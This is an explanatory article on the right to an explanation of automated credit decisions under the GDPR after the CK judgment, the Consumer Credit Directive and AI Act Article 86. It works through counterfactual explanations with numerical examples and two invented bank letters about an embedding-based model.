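Sending someone a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore not satisfy the Court by itself if the formula was complex. A scorecard with a dozen entries might be short and clear enough to hand over. Disclosing a neural network in full would be accurate but would not meet the standard. The Court added that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

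The words "actually applied" effectively require explanations to be faithful, though the Court did not say how to measure faithfulness, and common measures can disagree. A surrogate, such as a decision tree that only imitates the bank's model, is not the procedure the bank applied, even if the two usually agree.

CK had a similar problem, because the score she received did not match the one that apparently led to the refusal. The Court said that if the company had withheld the real credit profile, she could obtain it under her right of access to her data, and the company would have to explain how it arrived at the real result. By the same reasoning, a customer could probably obtain their own embedding as personal data the bank has generated, but a list of 1,024 numbers would not help them contest a decision.

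The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must allow a person to check that the decision was based on that information. The Court did not grant a general right to everything needed for such a check. CK can verify her personal data through the ordinary right of access, but she may see other people's scores only if a balancing of interests allows it.

### Who gets to see the secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests case by case.

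This arrangement suits models that decide from an embedding. Customers can't interpret the network's weights, which may be valuable to a competitor, but an authority could use them to rerun the decision and check the explanation. The customer could then get a short, verified explanation in named inputs. This would only work if the authority had the staff and computing power to run the model, and if the bank had kept the version it used and the customer's records as they stood on the day of the decision.

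Twelve days after the judgment, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade body. The authority told agencies to expect a high standard, saying that a blanket description of the scoring method will probably not be enough and that an explanation must relate to the individual's own case. It said that it would apply the ruling immediately, that companies citing a trade secret must show it the information where necessary, and that it can fine companies that fail to answer properly. It also offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring.

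The circular rules out sending every customer the same page about how the model works as an easy way to comply, though it is not a ruling on a particular explanation.

### Which rights apply in December 2026

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not guarantee an explanation if a loan officer genuinely weighs a score along with other information, because the decision may then not be "solely" automated. Two newer laws cover some of these cases.

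Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies whenever a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. The consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review. EU countries had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. The directive would probably not have helped CK, because it does not treat an ordinary service that customers pay for in instalments as credit.

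The directive also bars lenders from assessing creditworthiness with especially sensitive data, such as information about health. Raw transactions can reveal such data, for example through payments to a clinic or donations to a church. If a lender's model embeds all transactions together, the lender may have to remove these payments first or show that they do not affect the score.

The other law is the EU's AI Act. Its *Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance. Car and home insurance are not on the list. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must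 significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so in a case like CK's the duty would fall on the phone operator.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right. An AlgoSoc opinion piece therefore concludes that the article matters only to people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants the EU to interpret the article in light of CK's case and to issue guidelines. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. The AI Act refers to "meaningful explanations", so BEUC is wrong to argue that both laws use the words "meaningful information". Its argument from purpose is sound, though, because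 a person needs to understand a decision to challenge it under either law.

It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under *Article 113*, reproduced by Holistic AI, the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses listed in Annex III, these rules and the main related duties now start on 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, calls this perhaps the new regulation's most significant change.

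A refused applicant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers directly to the list in Annex III, but a transitional rule makes this difficult. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the postponed date, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. Every credit model that a private bank is using in December 2026 was in use before the postponed date, so the rule, read literally, leaves Article 86 with no effect on these models for now.

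| Right or duty | Who has to explain | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be the company that produces the score | Applies |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | Due to apply through national law since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the AI system | In application since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect on existing credit models |
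| AI Act, main duties for Annex III systems | Providers and users of the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

### Explaining a refusal by what would have changed it

As one example, the Court of Justice said the Vienna court might find it sufficient for CK to be told to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result in future, without requiring companies to disclose their models.

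Their method looks for the smallest change to a person's data that would give the desired output. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the person's record, x′ the altered record, f(x′) the model's score for it, y′ the score the person needs, and d the distance between the two records. The number λ sets how much it matters to reach y′, and the search raises λ until the score is close enough. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

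d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far people typically are from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ a lot on that input. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

Suppose a score is 20 minus the applicant's debt in thousands of euros, minus 2 for each late payment, and the pass mark is 8. An applicant with a debt of €8,000 and four late payments scores 4. The MAD is €4,000 for debt and 1 for late payments, so gaining a point by reducing debt adds half as much distance as gaining one by removing late payments. With λ at 0.125, the search lowers the debt by €3,000 and stops at a score of 7, because going further would add more distance than it would take off the weighted penalty for missing 8. With λ at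 12.5, it lowers the debt by €3,990 and reaches 7.99. The explanation is then that the bank would have approved the applicant if the debt had been €4,000.

This answer depends on how the distance treats the two inputs.

| Change that brings the score to 8 | Distance if the MAD of debt is 4 | Distance if the MAD of debt is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 less debt | 1 | 4 |
| Two fewer late payments | 2 | 2 |
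| €2,000 less debt and one fewer late payment | 1.5 | 3 |

If debt varied less among the bank's customers, the applicant's explanation would be about late payments instead, even though the model, the applicant and the score would be the same.

The method suits a model that decides from an embedding because it needs only the altered record and the new score, so nobody has to name a coordinate or a direction. But the search is harder for a purchase history than for two numbers. Wachter and colleagues adjust numerical inputs in small steps, and a payment to a supermarket can't turn gradually into a payment to a pharmacy. The bank could search the embedding instead, since it consists of numbers. If the embedding is (2, 1), the weights are (1, −1) and the pass mark is 2, the closest embedding that passes is (2.5, 0.5). But that embedding may not correspond to any purchase history, and the customer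 couldn't act on it. The bank therefore has to choose a list of understandable edits, such as removing a group of payments or moving salary dates, and run the model on the record after each one.

### Many answers, and some impossible ones

Most refusals have many counterfactuals, and so do cluster assignments. In the earlier example with centroids at (1, 4) and (3, 1), the case at (1.5, 3) leaves its cluster if input 1 rises above 2.75, if input 2 falls below about 2.17, or with some combination of smaller changes to both. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, but the company still chooses which ones to give.

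A counterfactual also shows only some of the data the model used. If the bank tells an applicant that €4,000 less debt would have been enough for approval, the applicant does not learn that the model also considered their address. Since the Court requires that people can understand which of their data the company used, a single counterfactual is unlikely to be sufficient without a list of those data.

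CK couldn't change her date of birth, and nobody can undo last year's late payments. A bank could exclude such impossible changes from the search, which makes sense for giving advice but would be a mistake if the purpose is to contest the decision. The expert's examples of the data behind CK's score included her sex. If changing only that entry would have given her a passing score, she could not have acted on the information, but she would have had a strong reason to complain. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts law students' grades, where some of the closest counterfactuals changed the student's race.

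The closest change that would reverse a decision can also be absurdly small. If an applicant is just below the pass mark, deleting one €3 coffee purchase might get them approved. Telling them this would describe the model accurately, but it would be useless as a reason for the refusal.

One change often leads to others. Suppose a customer took six cash advances, and deleting them and their fees from the history lowers the estimated risk from 12% to 7%, below the bank's limit of 8%. But the customer used the money to pay the rent. Without it, two rent payments would have failed, and the model might have estimated a risk of 13%. The statement "without the cash advances we would have approved the loan" would then be true of the edited record but false about what would have happened to the customer.

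Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020) that a change in an input may not correspond to anything a person can do, and that it may affect other parts of their life. They also point out that advice about the future assumes that the model stays the same, but a customer who follows the bank's advice for a year may then be scored by a new model with a different pass mark.

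These objections are serious when a counterfactual is used as advice, but weaker when it explains a decision the bank has already made. To contest a refusal, the customer needs to know how the model responded to the record it was given. A counterfactual can show this even if the change it describes is impossible or the bank has since replaced the model.

### Two letters about an embedding

The Court's standard can be applied to a loan refused by a model like nuFormer on the basis of an embedding. Both letters below are invented, and the assessments of them are one reading of the judgment, so a court could disagree. The first letter would probably not meet the standard.

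> We calculated your score of 412 with a neural network. It converted your transactions into 1,024 values, combined these with your credit file and treated all your data equally. Values 7, 212 and 880 had the most influence. We attach the full formula.

This may all be accurate, but the values mean nothing to the customer, and the formula is the kind of disclosure the Court called insufficient. The phrase "treated all your data equally" is no better than what Dun & Bradstreet told CK. The customer can't tell which payments mattered and so has nothing specific to dispute.

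The second letter has a better chance.

> We refused your loan automatically because our model estimated a 12% risk that you would be 65 days late with a payment within six months, and our limit is 8%. The model used your credit bureau record and your 150 most recent account transactions, from 4 August to 30 October 2026. For each transaction it used the day, the description, the approximate amount and whether money came in or went out. It compared these with patterns it learned from earlier customers who did or did not fall behind. We then ran the same model on altered versions of your record, leaving the rest unchanged each time. Without your six cash advances and their fees, the estimated risk would have been 7%, and we would have approved the loan. If your salary had arrived on the same day each month, the risk would have been 10%. Without the missed card payment in September, it would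 have been 9%. With both the regular salary date and no missed payment, it would have been 7%. You can ask for a copy of the data, correct mistakes, tell us why you disagree and have a member of staff review the decision.

This letter identifies the data and gives results for this customer alone. It reports several changes, including some that would not have been enough, which fits the Court's phrase about the "extent" of a variation better than reporting only the closest change would. If one of the cash advances belongs to somebody else, the customer can now say so. The bank discloses no weights, and an authority with access to the model could repeat all four tests.

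The letter could still fall short. The bank chose which changes to test, and one it didn't test might have mattered more. The letter also gives little explanation of why cash advances count against the customer. The Court cited official guidelines that call for a simple account of the rationale or criteria behind a decision, so a judge might want more. The bank might reply that earlier customers with similar advances missed payments more often. It would have to check that explanation too, because the network may be responding to something else that changes when the advances are removed, such as how often the account runs empty before payday.
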